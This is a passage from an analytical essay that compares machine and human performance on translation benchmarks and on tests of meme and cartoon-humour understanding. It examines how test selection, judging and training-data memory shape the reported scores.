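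Another team used Reddit posts full of misspellings, abbreviations and stretched words such as "mooooorreeee". Gemini 2.5 Pro, which human judges had ranked first for Russian on ordinary texts, came 13th on these posts. However, the team ranked the systems with an automatic score that sometimes rewarded copying a stretched word without translating it. Shy-hunyuan-MT won in Russian, Serbian and Icelandic, but its developers had trained it on automatic scores. The test is therefore better evidence that systems treat such posts very differently than it is of which system treats them best.

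*Up to Par?* (Sigurdsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 systems on Icelandic sports terms, using 300 passages about football, basketball, chess, gymnastics and golf with 971 uses of specialist terms. The systems had considerable difficulty with the terms. A wrong term can make a sports report unintelligible, and the Icelandic terms are long established, so a translator who follows the sport would know them. Counting correct terms automatically seems to work well here. *Scoring the Translation* (Steingrímsson and Sigurdsson) revised the count and compared it with people's assessments of six systems, and the results agreed.

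*Automated Evaluation for Terminology Translation Related to the EEA Agreement* (Hauksdottir and Steingrimsson, 2025) tested how well systems translate terms from the treaty that extends the European single market to Iceland. ONLINE-G, an anonymised online system, came first, although it does not score very highly on general texts. It came ninth on sports and 31st on the Reddit posts. GPT-4.1, one of the better systems on general Icelandic texts, came tenth on the treaty. A high rank on general texts is thus a poor guide to how well a system will translate in a particular field.

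The gender test used 1,000 English product reviews written in the first person. A translator working into Russian or Serbian must often mark the writer as male or female, because "I bought" has a different form for each. Most systems favoured masculine forms, and none leaned towards feminine forms overall. In each language, seven systems were roughly balanced, scoring between −10 and 10 on a scale from −100 (all feminine) to 100 (all masculine). Even those systems favoured masculine forms for some kinds of product and feminine forms for others.

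A human translator could not work out the writer's sex from most such reviews either. The nurses in the Czech example had to be men, so *sestra* was a mistake, but a masculine verb in a review of a kettle is only a guess. The gender test therefore measures bias across many guesses, not whether a machine fails where a person would succeed. Kocmi and colleagues' combined rankings for the specialised tests include no human translations, so they can reveal weaknesses but cannot show how machines compare with professionals.

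### Languages with little training data

Blind comparisons at WMT25 showed the best machine ahead of the human translator in some languages and behind in others. Lower-ranked machines reveal more about how much translation depends on training data. This table compares languages by ESA score, adding the tenth-best machine that people rated:

| From English into | Human | Best machine | Tenth-best machine |
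| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | 83.4 |
| Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | 85.8 |
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 72.6 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 51.7 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 39.9 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | 3.7 |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | 2.8 |

For translation into Chinese and Ukrainian, the tenth-best machine was within five points of the best. It was 22 points behind for Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal, and 38 points behind for Icelandic. Shy-hunyuan-MT scored 88.2 in Chinese and 1.7 in Bhojpuri. This variation suggests that much of a system's translation skill comes from having seen enough text in the language it writes in. Results should vary less between languages if the skill came mainly from a general ability to reason about the world.

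Gemini's lead over the human translator in Bhojpuri is still impressive, and the judges agreed well with one another (a correlation of 0.85), so a shortage of text in a language doesn't necessarily keep the best systems below human level.

Scores in Egyptian Arabic were very low for a different reason. Systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language that educated Egyptians also read. Judges were right to mark this down, since the task was to write Egyptian Arabic, but the systems may have fully understood the English.

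Machines made a more serious version of the same mistake in Maasai, often writing in Swahili, which belongs to another language family. The human translation scored just as badly, so either the translator did poor work or the judges were unreliable. Either way, the test lacks a usable human baseline, and nobody can tell how far machines are from a competent Maasai translator until someone commissions translations that Maasai readers accept.

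Zouhar and colleagues' benchmark includes even rarer languages. One contributor submitted the question "What's your name?" in Sandawe, a language of Tanzania, to be translated into Arabic. Claude Haiku 4.5 responded that it could not translate the text, Gemini 2.5 Flash translated it as "Who are you?", and another model translated it as a question about whether the listener had seen the rabbit. Any child who speaks Sandawe understands the question, but hardly anyone else does, so the failure shows a gap in the models' knowledge and is only weak evidence against their general intelligence.

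### Literature and puns

Literature received the highest scores at WMT25, but the method of marking errors may not suit it. Ran Zhang, Wei Zhao and Steffen Eger tested this in a study first released in 2024, which compared published human translations of literary paragraphs with the output of nine systems in four language pairs. Students who marked errors by the MQM method scored nearly 60% of the human translations no higher than the machine ones, but judges who picked the best and worst versions chose the human translation 80% to 100% of the time. The machine versions were more literal and less varied. The systems date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the gap may have changed, but the result is a good reason to distrust high literary scores based on counting errors.

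Translators' own examples help explain why the two methods disagree. *More on AI Translation* (languagehat, 2025) quotes Victoria Livingstone, who once checked translations for a living. An American advertisement began, "Imagine water pollution as rubber duckies." ChatGPT translated "rubber duckies" literally into Spanish as *patitos de hule*. The phrase is correct, but Livingstone's colleague from Mexico City had found it bizarre as the ad's central image because the toy is not iconic in Mexico as it is in the United States. Livingstone and her colleague had used the word for "toys" instead.

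Livingstone also cites the literary translator Daniel Hahn's example of a French character who asks, "T'es fatigué, toi?" The literal meaning is "Are you tired?", but the informal *toi* shows that two people who used to speak formally have grown closer. An English translator has to convey that change some other way. Professionals chose both examples to make a point, so the examples illustrate the problem but don't show how often it occurs.

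Translating a pun draws on both of the abilities that people have proposed as signs of general intelligence. The translator has to get the joke and then build a new one, since the words that sound alike in one language rarely do so in another. In a Thai example from the Last Translation Benchmark, the text repeats the word for elephant, *chang*, with a shorter vowel to describe a shorter, fatter elephant. An English version must keep the squat animal and play on the sound or spelling of its name:

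| Translator | English version | Keeps the squat elephant | Keeps the wordplay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human contributor | "elephant? elefat!" | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma 4 | "Elephant? Chunky!" | Roughly | No |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | "Standing? Sitting!" | No | No |

Gemma 4 seems to have understood at least part of the joke but failed to recreate it. A pass-or-fail score does not capture this difference, so a failed pun translation is weak evidence that a model lacks a sense of what is funny. Asking the model to explain the joke first would test its understanding separately from its ability to recreate the joke. Showing the model the rule helps less with puns than with the nurses example, because a rule that requires a creative pun gives no hint of how to make one.

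Zouhar and colleagues used a language model to label the difficulties in all 3,456 examples. It labeled 196 as containing wordplay and 152 as containing references to internet culture. In one of these, a French speaker says that Aloïs is no longer *mon pain*, literally "my bread", which is slang for "my crush". Several models translated it as "bread" and others as "boyfriend". Avoiding both mistakes requires knowing how a particular group talks online, and so does understanding many memes.

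### Whether these tests exaggerate machines' weakness

Scores on the Last Translation Benchmark are low partly because of how contributors chose the texts. A text qualifies only if nearly all the systems fail on it, and contributors needed about ten attempts to produce one. In *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts*, Zouhar, Xu and colleagues (2025) found most real-world test items so easy for current systems that they had a language model repeatedly rewrite texts to make them harder. Gemini's 44% is therefore not the share of ordinary sentences that it translates correctly.

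Chance alone does not explain why the ten systems whose output contributors saw failed on the selected texts. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, whose output contributors never saw, passed only 21% and 18% of the texts. These two should have done far better if the other systems' failures had been random.

The human score of 99% also results from the selection, since the same person wrote the text, the translation and the rules. Separately, 22 people rated translations of 317 examples. Before seeing the rules, they gave the human translations an average of 81.4 out of 100 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 77.0. After seeing the rules, they gave 90.8 and 68.1, so the gap grew from 4 points to 23. The raters may have overlooked real mistakes at first, or the rules may have led them to care about details they had reasonably thought unimportant. Probably both happened, and telling them apart would require asking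 other readers how much each mistake matters.

The human score also combines the work of hundreds of people, each writing in languages they know. German appears in 354 of the 3,456 examples, so a perfect translator who knew only English and German would pass at most about 10% of the full set. Compared with one such translator on the full set, Gemini is already superhuman. That breadth is an achievement, but a client who needs a German contract translated will compare Gemini with a German translator.

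Professional translators make mistakes too, and reviewers have repeatedly found them in the human translations at WMT. One could build the opposite benchmark by collecting texts that eight out of ten translators get wrong and keeping only those that a machine gets right. Long documents full of rare drug names, with an hour to finish, would be good candidates. Machines would win easily, but the result would be as poor a measure of overall skill as the present scores are.

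A fair comparison would give the same texts to machines and to several professionals in each language pair. None of the professionals should have written the examples or seen the rules. Both sides should have the same context, instructions and access to reference works. The organisers should mix difficult texts with ordinary ones, so that nobody knows where to expect the difficulties, and choose the difficult ones without first checking whether machines or people fail on them. Judges should apply the rules without knowing who produced each translation. The texts also have to be new, to avoid contamination.

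Such a test need not be large. With 300 difficult texts, chance would shift each side's pass rate by no more than about six percentage points. If professionals passed 90% of texts like those in the benchmark, Gemini's 44% would be a serious weakness in a system that leads so many rankings. If they passed 50%, Gemini would nearly match them, even on the texts that contributors thought it was most likely to fail.

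## Experiments on understanding memes

Experiments on memes can test understanding directly by asking a system to explain the joke or answer questions about it. Priyadarshini and Cotton did neither in the experiment they offered to support their proposal.

### Five templates and 750 images

Priyadarshini and Cotton submitted their paper in April 2021. They feared that machines might outgrow human control, so they looked for tasks that people can do and machines cannot. They suggested memes as a way "to combat Technological Singularity, should it happen in the future", but they do not explain how failing to understand a meme would restrain a machine.

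They gathered 150 variants of each of five meme templates: "Distracted Boyfriend"; "Roll Safe", a man tapping his temple as if he has just had a clever idea; "Left Exit", a car swerving off a motorway at the last moment; "Overly Attached Girlfriend", a young woman staring into the camera; and "Chubby Bubbles Girl", a girl running with a bottle of bubble mixture.

Their program first tried to read the caption with Tesseract, free software that turns pictures of letters into text. It ran Tesseract both alone and with each of two neural networks that locate text in an image. It then tried to label the emotion on any face. For this, the researchers trained three networks on about 36,000 small greyscale photographs of faces, sorted into anger, happiness, sadness, surprise, fear and neutral, and chose the best, which had a validation accuracy of 79%. The program succeeded on a meme if it got both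 the text and the emotion right.

It recovered the full text of at most 35 of the 150 "Roll Safe" images, or 23%, and this was its best template. For "Chubby Bubbles Girl" the figure was 20. Tilted and blurred letters caused trouble, and so did captions that stood side by side, because the software read straight across both. The results for faces varied even more:

| Template | What the program did | How the researchers classified it |
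| --- | --- | --- |
| Chubby Bubbles Girl | Detected no emotion | False negatives |
| Distracted Boyfriend | Labelled 30 emotions correctly and 140 wrongly | True positives and false positives |
| Left Exit | Detected no emotion, and there was none to detect | True negatives |
| Overly Attached Girlfriend | Labelled 136 emotions correctly and 2 wrongly | True positives and false positives, plus 12 false negatives |
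| Roll Safe | Detected no emotion | False negatives |

Priyadarshini and Cotton concluded that AI is incompetent at understanding memes and that the problem may remain unsolvable forever.

### Why this was not a test of comprehension

Suppose a "Roll Safe" meme has the caption "You can't fail the exam if you don't take it". A perfect version of the program would output that sentence and the word "happy". The output would not include the joke, which is that the man is proud of terrible advice. No part of the program related the words to the picture, and nobody asked it what any meme meant. A perfect score would therefore not have shown comprehension, and the low scores mostly show how badly the text-reading software of 2021 read text on decorated images.

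The car in "Left Exit" has no face, so the program was right to report no emotion. People still find these memes funny, so labelling faces is not even necessary for understanding them.

The researchers also did not have people label the same faces for comparison, though they assert that people understand memes easily. People might well disagree about whether the boyfriend looks happy, surprised or neither. Without knowing how often they disagree, we can't tell how bad 140 wrong labels are.

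Those labels raise another difficulty, because 30 and 140 add up to 170 and the set had only 150 images. The photograph shows three people, so perhaps the researchers counted faces instead of images, but then the total should have been closer to 450. They also define a false negative as an emotion that the program detects where there is none, and then use the term for the opposite case, the emotions it missed in "Roll Safe". This matters because they measure success partly by *sensitivity*:

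sensitivity = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

The program had no recorded false negatives for "Distracted Boyfriend", so its sensitivity for that meme is 30 / (30 + 0) = 1, a perfect score, even though it got 140 of 170 labels wrong.

### Whether endless variety makes memes unsolvable

Priyadarshini and Cotton expect that AI will never be able to understand memes, because memes vary endlessly. They reason that if the *n* memes a system has learned from have nothing in common, the system has no pattern to apply to meme *n* + 1.

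The same could be said of sentences. Most sentences in today's newspaper have never appeared before, but people can read them and machines can translate them because they combine familiar words in familiar ways. Memes also reuse familiar patterns. In nearly every "Distracted Boyfriend" meme, somebody neglects what they have for something more tempting, so a reader who knows this needs only the three labels to interpret a new one. The researchers doubt that such patterns exist, but their own collection, with 150 variants of each template, is full of them. If memes had no patterns, people could not learn to understand them either.

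The argument is partly right, because a new meme may refer to an event that happened after a system's training ended, and skill with older memes won't supply the missing fact. But someone returning from six months at sea has the same trouble and recovers by catching up on the news.

In *M-QUEST*, De Giorgis, Chen and Ilievski (2026) make a more careful case that memes are hard. They call meme understanding AI-complete because it takes common-sense reasoning, and they list ten elements of it, including background knowledge, the maker's intent, the community a meme addresses and the analogy between its words and its picture. This describes what the task requires but leaves open whether a machine could do it. Their own method is some evidence that one could. They had a small open model write questions and answers about 1,000 memes from a collection used in research on hate speech. For 307 of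 the memes, human judges accepted both the model's question about whether the meme was harmful and its answer.

### From one joke to nine thousand questions

In March 2023, less than two years after Priyadarshini and Cotton submitted their paper, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* showed a model explaining a visual joke. The three-panel image, from Reddit, shows a smartphone that appears to charge through a VGA connector, the bulky blue plug that once connected computers to monitors. When a user asked what was funny, GPT-4 described each panel and explained that it was absurd to plug a large, outdated connector into a small, modern phone.

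A single model had read the text, recognised the objects and connected them with the knowledge that one was old and the other new. But the developer had chosen this one example, so it showed that a machine could explain such a joke, not how often it would. Reddit users may also have explained the joke in comments included in GPT-4's training data. *The Dawn of LMMs* (2023) later tested the image-reading version of GPT-4 on memes, with prompts such as "Can you explain the meme?", but it too presented examples rather than a success rate.

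To get such a rate, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MemeQA*, wrote 9,031 multiple-choice questions about 950 English-language memes from Facebook, on subjects such as politics, health and conspiracy theories. They divided comprehension into seven aspects. One of their memes uses the template "Woman Yelling at a Cat", in which a furious woman faces an unimpressed cat:

| Aspect | Answer for this meme |
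| --- | --- |
| Visual cues | An angry woman with the label "Anti-Maskers", and a cat-shaped cloud with the label "God" |
| Background knowledge | The template mocks the woman as ignorant and overwrought; Covid-19 can kill |
| Intermediate conclusion | God is laughing at anti-maskers |
| Target | Anti-maskers |
| Sentiment towards the target | Negative |
| Action towards the target | Criticising |
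| Intent | To criticise anti-maskers for being ignorant and risking their lives |

Annotators wrote a paragraph interpreting each meme, and the team took the correct answers from these paragraphs. The first set of wrong answers was so weak that Qwen2-VL, an open model, scored around 90%. The team therefore had another model write new wrong answers for every question that Qwen2-VL got right, and repeated this until its score levelled off. People then answered the questions without seeing the answer key, and the team dropped the 12% of questions where their answers differed from the key.

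On the final test, OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 59.6% across the question types and people averaged 81.9%. Random guessing would have scored 10.9%, because many questions have several correct options and require exactly the right set. The gap between people and GPT-4o was widest on questions about the meme's intent, where people scored 98% and GPT-4o 60%. It was narrow on questions about which background facts were relevant, where people scored 67% and GPT-4o 61%. People matched the answer key only two thirds of the time on those questions, so the key probably includes some debatable judgements about relevance.

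The overall gap looks larger than it would on ordinary questions because the team kept wrong answers that fooled a machine and questions on which a person agreed with the answer key. Contributors to the Last Translation Benchmark similarly kept texts that systems failed and people passed. The human baseline of 81.9% came from only two students, with each question assigned to one of them, so it measures how those two people performed and not how meme readers perform in general.

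Training Qwen2-VL on part of the benchmark raised its score on the rest from 38% to 70%, ahead of GPT-4o. The few thousand training questions, which were about other memes, may have taught the model something about irony, but they also taught it which kinds of answers the benchmark's makers preferred. The trained model still had odd habits, such as avoiding correct statements that began with cautious phrases like "many believe".

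### Sounds and videos

Many memes are clips, such as the one of the wizard in *The Lord of the Rings* shouting "You shall not pass!" at a monster. *AVMeme Exam* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,032 clips of speech, songs, music and sound effects, each with one multiple-choice question. Twenty-seven researchers who had grown up in different countries collected clips that they recognised and used themselves. For the wizard clip, the question was how a college student might use it humorously, and the best answer was to describe how hard a final exam had been.

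After removing questions that were too easy to guess, Jiang and colleagues tested 19 models on the remaining 846 clips. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first with 80.0%, or 76.6% when it had only the sound. The best open model, Qwen3-Omni, scored 57.4%. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 90% of questions about spoken words, 83% of those requiring outside knowledge, 75% of those about why a clip was funny or popular, and 71% of those about how people use the clip. It did much better in English (86%) than in Persian (56%).

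Giving Gemini 3 Pro more time to reason helped it recognise clips but hardly helped with humour or usage. One question played a sound effect and asked where the listener would probably be afterwards. The sound plays when the player's character dies in *Grand Theft Auto V*, and the character then reappears at a hospital, so the question can't be answered by analysing the sound alone. With little reasoning, the model interpreted the noise as a slamming metal door and answered "Another world". With more reasoning, it recognised the game.

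The human comparison was better than MemeQA's. Ten native speakers of English and ten of Chinese, all frequent internet users aged 18 to 35, answered questions about 37 or 38 clips each. They saw only clips in their own language or without words, and could not search the web. Before seeing each question, they reported whether they knew the clip, and they did much better on clips they knew. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model that scored 64% on the main test, did about as well as the participants did on familiar clips, and Qwen3-Omni slightly outperformed the average participant over all clips.

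Gemini 3 Pro scored 16 points above Gemini 2.5 Flash on the main test, so it very probably outperformed the participants even on clips they knew. Measured against those participants, a machine had passed a meme test by January 2026. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model may have learned about most of the internet's famous clips in training, while one person has seen only a fraction of them.

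### The newest scores

In a multiple-choice test, a system only has to recognise a good explanation, not produce one. *MemeBench* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) therefore had 26 models explain 1,253 memes in their own words. The team collected 768 Chinese and 485 English memes between June and December 2025, half of them about anime, comics and games. One meme shows Zhuge Liang, an ancient Chinese official, holding an Oscar statuette. In a famous story, he weeps at the funeral of his rival Zhou Yu, and the joke is that his grief deserves an acting award. A model described the official and the statuette correctly, but did not recognise Zhuge Liang and took the scene for political scheming.

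A bilingual annotator wrote a reference explanation of each meme, and Gemini 3.1 Pro turned it into a checklist of about twelve points in four groups. An explanation succeeded only if it covered every point, according to both Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1. Two people familiar with online memes explained 150 of the memes from the same instructions. These are the percentages of explanations that covered every point in each group, and in all four:

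| | Describes the picture | Names the characters and works | Supplies the background | Explains the joke | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People (150 memes) | 97.0 | 94.0 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 83.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.3 | 74.6 | 69.7 | 76.7 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.5 | 58.7 | 55.1 | 60.7 | 40.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.7 | 50.4 | 50.9 | 57.9 | 38.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.1 | 59.2 | 54.5 | 58.7 | 37.9 |

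Companies have released stronger models since July 2026, when Wang and colleagues published these results, so the best current score is probably higher.

Scores in the last column are low partly because a single omission makes an explanation fail. If a model covered each of 12.2 points independently with probability *p*, it would cover them all with probability *p*^12.2, so Gemini's 60.3% would correspond to *p* = 0.96 and the human 83.0% to *p* = 0.985. Omissions actually cluster, because a model that doesn't recognise a character will usually miss several points at once, so Gemini's true rate per point is lower than 96%. But the calculation shows how an all-or-nothing rule can turn a small difference per point into a large one per meme. When Wang and colleagues required only three of the four groups, Gemini's score rose to 73.5%.

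Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the checklists and helped to judge its own answers. GPT-5.1 gave higher scores than Gemini did, and as the only judge it would have given Gemini 72.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 55.1%, so Gemini's lead did not depend on judging itself. Gemini may still have had an advantage from phrasing the checklists.

When Gemini named everyone in a meme correctly and supplied all the background, it also explained the joke 97% of the time. Otherwise, it did so only 42% of the time. Some of this difference is unsurprising, since understanding a joke makes it easier to choose the relevant facts. Even so, Gemini's main weakness was failing to identify who or what the meme referred to.

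A low score on MemeBench is therefore weak evidence against general intelligence, as is a failure to translate Sandawe. Gemini succeeded on 77% of the English memes and 50% of the Chinese ones. The Chinese memes came from a different website, and a larger share of them were about anime, comics and games, so language may not be the main reason for the gap.

Web search, which should help if the models lack knowledge, improved scores only a little. Ordinary searches raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 40.9% to 44.1%, and searches that began by looking up likely characters in a database of about 5,000 raised it to 47.8%. Gemini scored 60.6% and 63.9% with the same two methods. With the database, Gemini corrected 26.5% of its earlier failures but failed on 11.5% of its earlier successes, sometimes because it overlooked details of the picture after reading the retrieved material. Overlooking those details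 is a more significant weakness than not recognising Zhuge Liang, because people who look up a reference seldom forget what the picture showed.

In *I Came, I Saw, I Explained*, Zhou, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) tested eight models' ability to detect six kinds of figurative meaning in three collections of memes. All eight strongly tended to report figurative meaning even in memes that had none. This tendency would raise a model's score on a test that contained only memes with figurative meaning.

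### Guessing and remembering

A system can answer many questions about a meme without seeing or hearing it. Jiang and colleagues gave three models their full set of questions without the clips and told them to guess. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 35% right, Grok 4 got 38% and GPT-5.1 got 41%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 68% with sound and picture, so it could get about half that score without the clips. The questions themselves contained clues. For example, the answer to a question about a famous science fiction film from the late 1970s is almost always *Star Wars*.

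The team removed the questions that all three models had guessed, which reduced the guessing rates to between 20% and 28%. Nguyen and colleagues similarly dropped the MemeQA questions that a text-only model answered correctly, about 30% of those remaining at that stage. GPT-4o scored 80% on the dropped questions, 20 points higher than on the rest. Free-form explanations are harder to guess, though a caption alone may still reveal the joke.

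Published explanations are a more difficult problem. The website KnowYourMeme describes the origin, spread and meaning of thousands of memes, and Shao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *MemeTrace*, built a database of more than 21,000 of its entries. A model that has trained on the same pages may be able to recite what a template means. Suppose it remembers explanations for a share *m* of the memes in a test and can explain a share *u* of the others for itself. Its score will be

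*s* = *m* + (1 − *m*)*u*

If the score is 80% and the model remembers half the explanations, *u* is 60%. If it remembers a fifth of them, *u* is 75%. Outsiders rarely know *m*, so they cannot work out *u* from a score on famous memes.

AVMeme Exam offers some evidence of how much models rely on this kind of memory. When Jiang and colleagues gave the models the name of each meme, accuracy rose by roughly ten points, because the models could draw on text about it from their training data. To prevent this, they had disguised the names of the files they uploaded to the Google and OpenAI models.

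A model can fairly rely on remembering what a template means, since people also have to learn the meaning of "Distracted Boyfriend". But a test is weaker evidence of understanding if the model has already seen an explanation of the exact joke, as may have happened with the photograph of Obama and the scale.

Shao and colleagues built a system that reads a meme's caption, looks for similar images in a database, and then searches the web until it rates the evidence as sufficient to write a report. Three members of the research team rated its reports on 100 classic and recent memes for correctness, on a scale from 1 to 5. The reports averaged 4.84, compared with 4.21 for GPT-4o without search. Such reports are useful to website moderators, but they are ambiguous evidence of comprehension because, for a classic meme, the system may have found an existing explanation and summarised it.

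### Whose culture, and in which year

The human score on a meme test depends on who takes it. Two bilingual fans of online culture scored 83% on MemeBench, and a random sample of adults would surely have scored much lower. Gemini might already beat such a sample by a wide margin, but nobody has compared them.

Jiang and colleagues handled this best, by matching people to clips in their own language and recording what those people already knew. Their approach is still incomplete, because speakers of one language belong to many communities. The people who collected the clips were also mostly doctoral students aged 22 to 35, whose idea of a famous meme may differ from a teenager's or a grandmother's.

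Answer keys also go out of date because memes change meaning. Pepe the Frog began as a harmless comic-strip character in 2005. American far-right groups later adopted it as a symbol, and in 2019 protesters in Hong Kong used it in their campaign for democracy.

The age of a meme affects models as well. Accuracy on AVMeme Exam was highest for clips from 1980 to 2000 and lower for those from before 1980 or after 2020. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the web covers the middle period most thoroughly. If so, models' scores on an old test set could rise as more people write about its memes, even if the models get no better at understanding new jokes.

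### A test on newly made memes

Using unpublished memes would prevent most of these problems. The organisers could choose five communities that differ in language and interests, and pay members of each to make 240 memes during the month before the test. Half could put new captions on known templates. The rest could use the makers' own photographs, so a system could not rely on a template's usual meaning. *From Perception to Punchline* (2025), a study of machine-made memes, used 20 unfamiliar templates for a similar reason.

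Some of the memes should come in pairs that differ in one detail, like Bar-Hillel's sentences about the inkstand. In a "Distracted Boyfriend" meme, a student might neglect an essay for a video game in one version and do the reverse in the other. A system that only recites the template's meaning would miss the difference, so systems should get credit only if they explain both versions. The organisers should also include ordinary photographs with plain captions, to catch systems that explain a joke where there is none.

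Each maker would write down the meme's intended meaning, and two other members of the community would explain the meme without seeing what the maker wrote. If all three disagreed, the organisers would drop the meme. A separate group must provide the human baseline. Otherwise the selection would favour the people being tested, as it did the human contributors to the Last Translation Benchmark.

The test itself would have these conditions:

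| Condition | What it would reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Models and community members explain each meme without help | How they compare on knowledge and reasoning together |
| Both may search the web | Whether a system can find out about a recent event, as people do |
| Both receive a short note with the background facts | Whether a system can get the joke once it has the facts |
| Models receive the caption without the picture | How much of their score comes from guessing |
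| People from the other four communities explain the memes | How much the jokes depend on local knowledge |

Each condition would need different participants, since nobody can explain a joke afresh after reading the note. Members of the community would judge the explanations without knowing who wrote them. A strict word limit would help hide the source, because models often write longer answers than people.

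The numbers are large enough to be useful. If both sides explain about 85% of *n* memes correctly, the margin of error for the difference between them is roughly

1.96 × √(2 × 0.85 × 0.15 / *n*)

That is about 3 percentage points for all 1,200 memes and 6.4 points for the 240 from one community. The organisers could announce beforehand that a system passes if they can be confident it is no more than ten points behind the members of every community. It could then score up to 3.6 points below the members of each community and still pass. No individual could come that close in all five communities without help, so a system that passed would already understand a wider range of popular culture than any one person.

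The organisers can use each set of memes only once, because after they publish the results, the memes and their explanations will enter the training data of later models.

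## Experiments on explaining, judging and writing jokes

Understanding a meme is only one part of a sense of humour. People also notice when something is a joke, guess what will make others laugh and make up their own jokes. A cartoon used in *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (Narad, Suresh et al., 2025) shows how these abilities differ. A politician at a podium in a forest addresses a deer, a snake, a frog and some birds, and the caption is "As a weasel, I need your vote."

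| Ability | What it takes here |
| --- | --- |
| Recognising a joke | Noticing that the caption is not a serious appeal for votes |
| Explaining it | Saying that "weasel" is both an animal and an insult for politicians |
| Predicting what people find funny | Judging whether readers will prefer this caption to another |
| Writing a joke | Coming up with a better caption |

Being able to explain, judge or write jokes does not guarantee being able to do the other two. Many people can explain every joke in a sitcom but could not write a scene of one. Machines also have some of these abilities without the others, sometimes in ways that would be strange in a person.

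### Three tasks from a cartoon contest

*The New Yorker*'s weekly caption contest, which Albert Wenger had suggested as a test for AGI, made it possible to compare people and models on a large scale. In *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?*, Jack Hessel and colleagues took 704 cartoons from 14 years of contests and set three tasks:

- *Matching*: choose which of five captions belongs to a cartoon. The other four were finalists for different cartoons, so all five are good jokes.
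- *Ranking*: choose the better of two captions for the same cartoon. The magazine's editors or a large online crowd had favoured one of them.
- *Explanation*: write why a caption is funny. Judges then choose between this explanation and one by a member of the research team.

In one cartoon the coffee mugs are enormous, and the winning caption is "Can you please pass the cow?" A model has to connect huge mugs with a huge amount of milk to match the caption to the cartoon. The ranking task also requires it to prefer this caption to one about a meeting of insomniacs, which fits the picture but is less funny.

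The results from 2023 for the first two tasks were:

| Task | Guessing | GPT-4 | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching captions to cartoons | 20% | 84.5% | 94.0% |
| Predicting the crowd's favourite | 50% | 73.3% | 83.7% |
| Predicting the editors' choice | 50% | 68.2% | 64.6% |

GPT-4 worked from descriptions of the cartoons rather than the images. People had written these descriptions and included notes on what was odd about each scene, so they had already done part of the task. The best system that took the images as input scored only 62% on matching. The human scores came from two of the researchers and a third person who knew the project.

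A program can predict the editors' choices without getting the jokes, so the machine's apparent success in the last row of the table doesn't show that it understood them. Hessel and colleagues trained one program on the captions alone. It scored 19% on matching, no better than a guess, but predicted the editors' choices 64.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as people did. The wording of the captions must have contained clues to which ones were finalists.

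On the explanation task, judges preferred the human's version to GPT-4's in 68% of comparisons. All three judges preferred the human explanation in 39 of the 130 cases and GPT-4's in 8, and they split on the other 83. GPT-4 often misinterpreted the scene. In one cartoon, two cave dwellers in a hole look at a man in a cave, and one of them says he is not a fan of modern architecture. GPT-4 took the hole, rather than the cave, to be the modern architecture. Models were improving fast, though. The team's earlier system, a version of GPT-3, had lost 88% of its comparisons.

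### Newer models and different people

Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, gave the same matching and ranking tasks to 21 non-experts and a professional with long experience of the contest. They added two harder ranking tasks based on readers' votes. One compares a top-ten caption with one that placed about 1,000th, and the other compares a caption ranked in the thirties with one ranked just below 300th.

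| | Matching | Ranking | Top ten or 1,000th | Thirties or 300th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert | 100% | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Non-experts | 53% | 66% | 55% | 52% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 83% | 63% | 69% | 55% |
| Specially trained open model | 69% | 76% | 63% | 51% |

The non-experts scored 53% on matching, while the researchers in the earlier study had scored 94%. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, is 30 points ahead of the non-experts and 11 points behind the researchers, so whether it outperforms people depends on the comparison group. Familiarity with the magazine probably explains much of the gap between the two groups. Memory may also have contributed to the expert's perfect scores, because someone who has followed the contest for years could recognise the finalists. The same expert did poorly at predicting readers' votes. Vural and colleagues suggest that professionals value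 originality and craft, while the crowd prefers jokes that are easy to get.

The specially trained model started as Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers first trained it on discussions and guides by people who write captions, then on worked examples showing what is odd in a picture and how the right caption makes sense of it. Finally, they rewarded correct answers, with a bonus for reasoning that referred to details of the picture and followed the advice of caption writers. Its accuracy at ranking captions by how much people liked them rose from 56% to 76%, ten points above the non-experts. But it remained 14 points behind o3 at matching captions to their cartoons. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025) likewise reports that a small amount of data on human preferences can bring a model's rankings to expert level.

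A survey published in July 2026, *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs*, compares ten open models and GPT-4o on seven humour tests. GPT-4o matched 82% of captions to their cartoons, and the best open model matched 62%. But GPT-4o was worse at judging whether a picture was meant to be funny. It was right 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the best open model and 85% for people. Evidently, a model can be good at matching captions to cartoons without being good at telling funny pictures from ordinary ones.

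Extra reasoning raised scores on some tests and lowered them on others. A version of Qwen3-VL that reasons before it answers recognised dark humour 66% of the time, compared with 49% for the ordinary version, but its caption matching fell from 51% to 46%. A few of the survey's scores look like technical failures. For example, Gemma 4 counted the characters in manga panels correctly only 13% of the time, while a much smaller model did so 85% of the time. The survey did not test the strongest closed models of 2026, so people's lead on these tasks may already be smaller or gone.

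### Explanations with checkable parts

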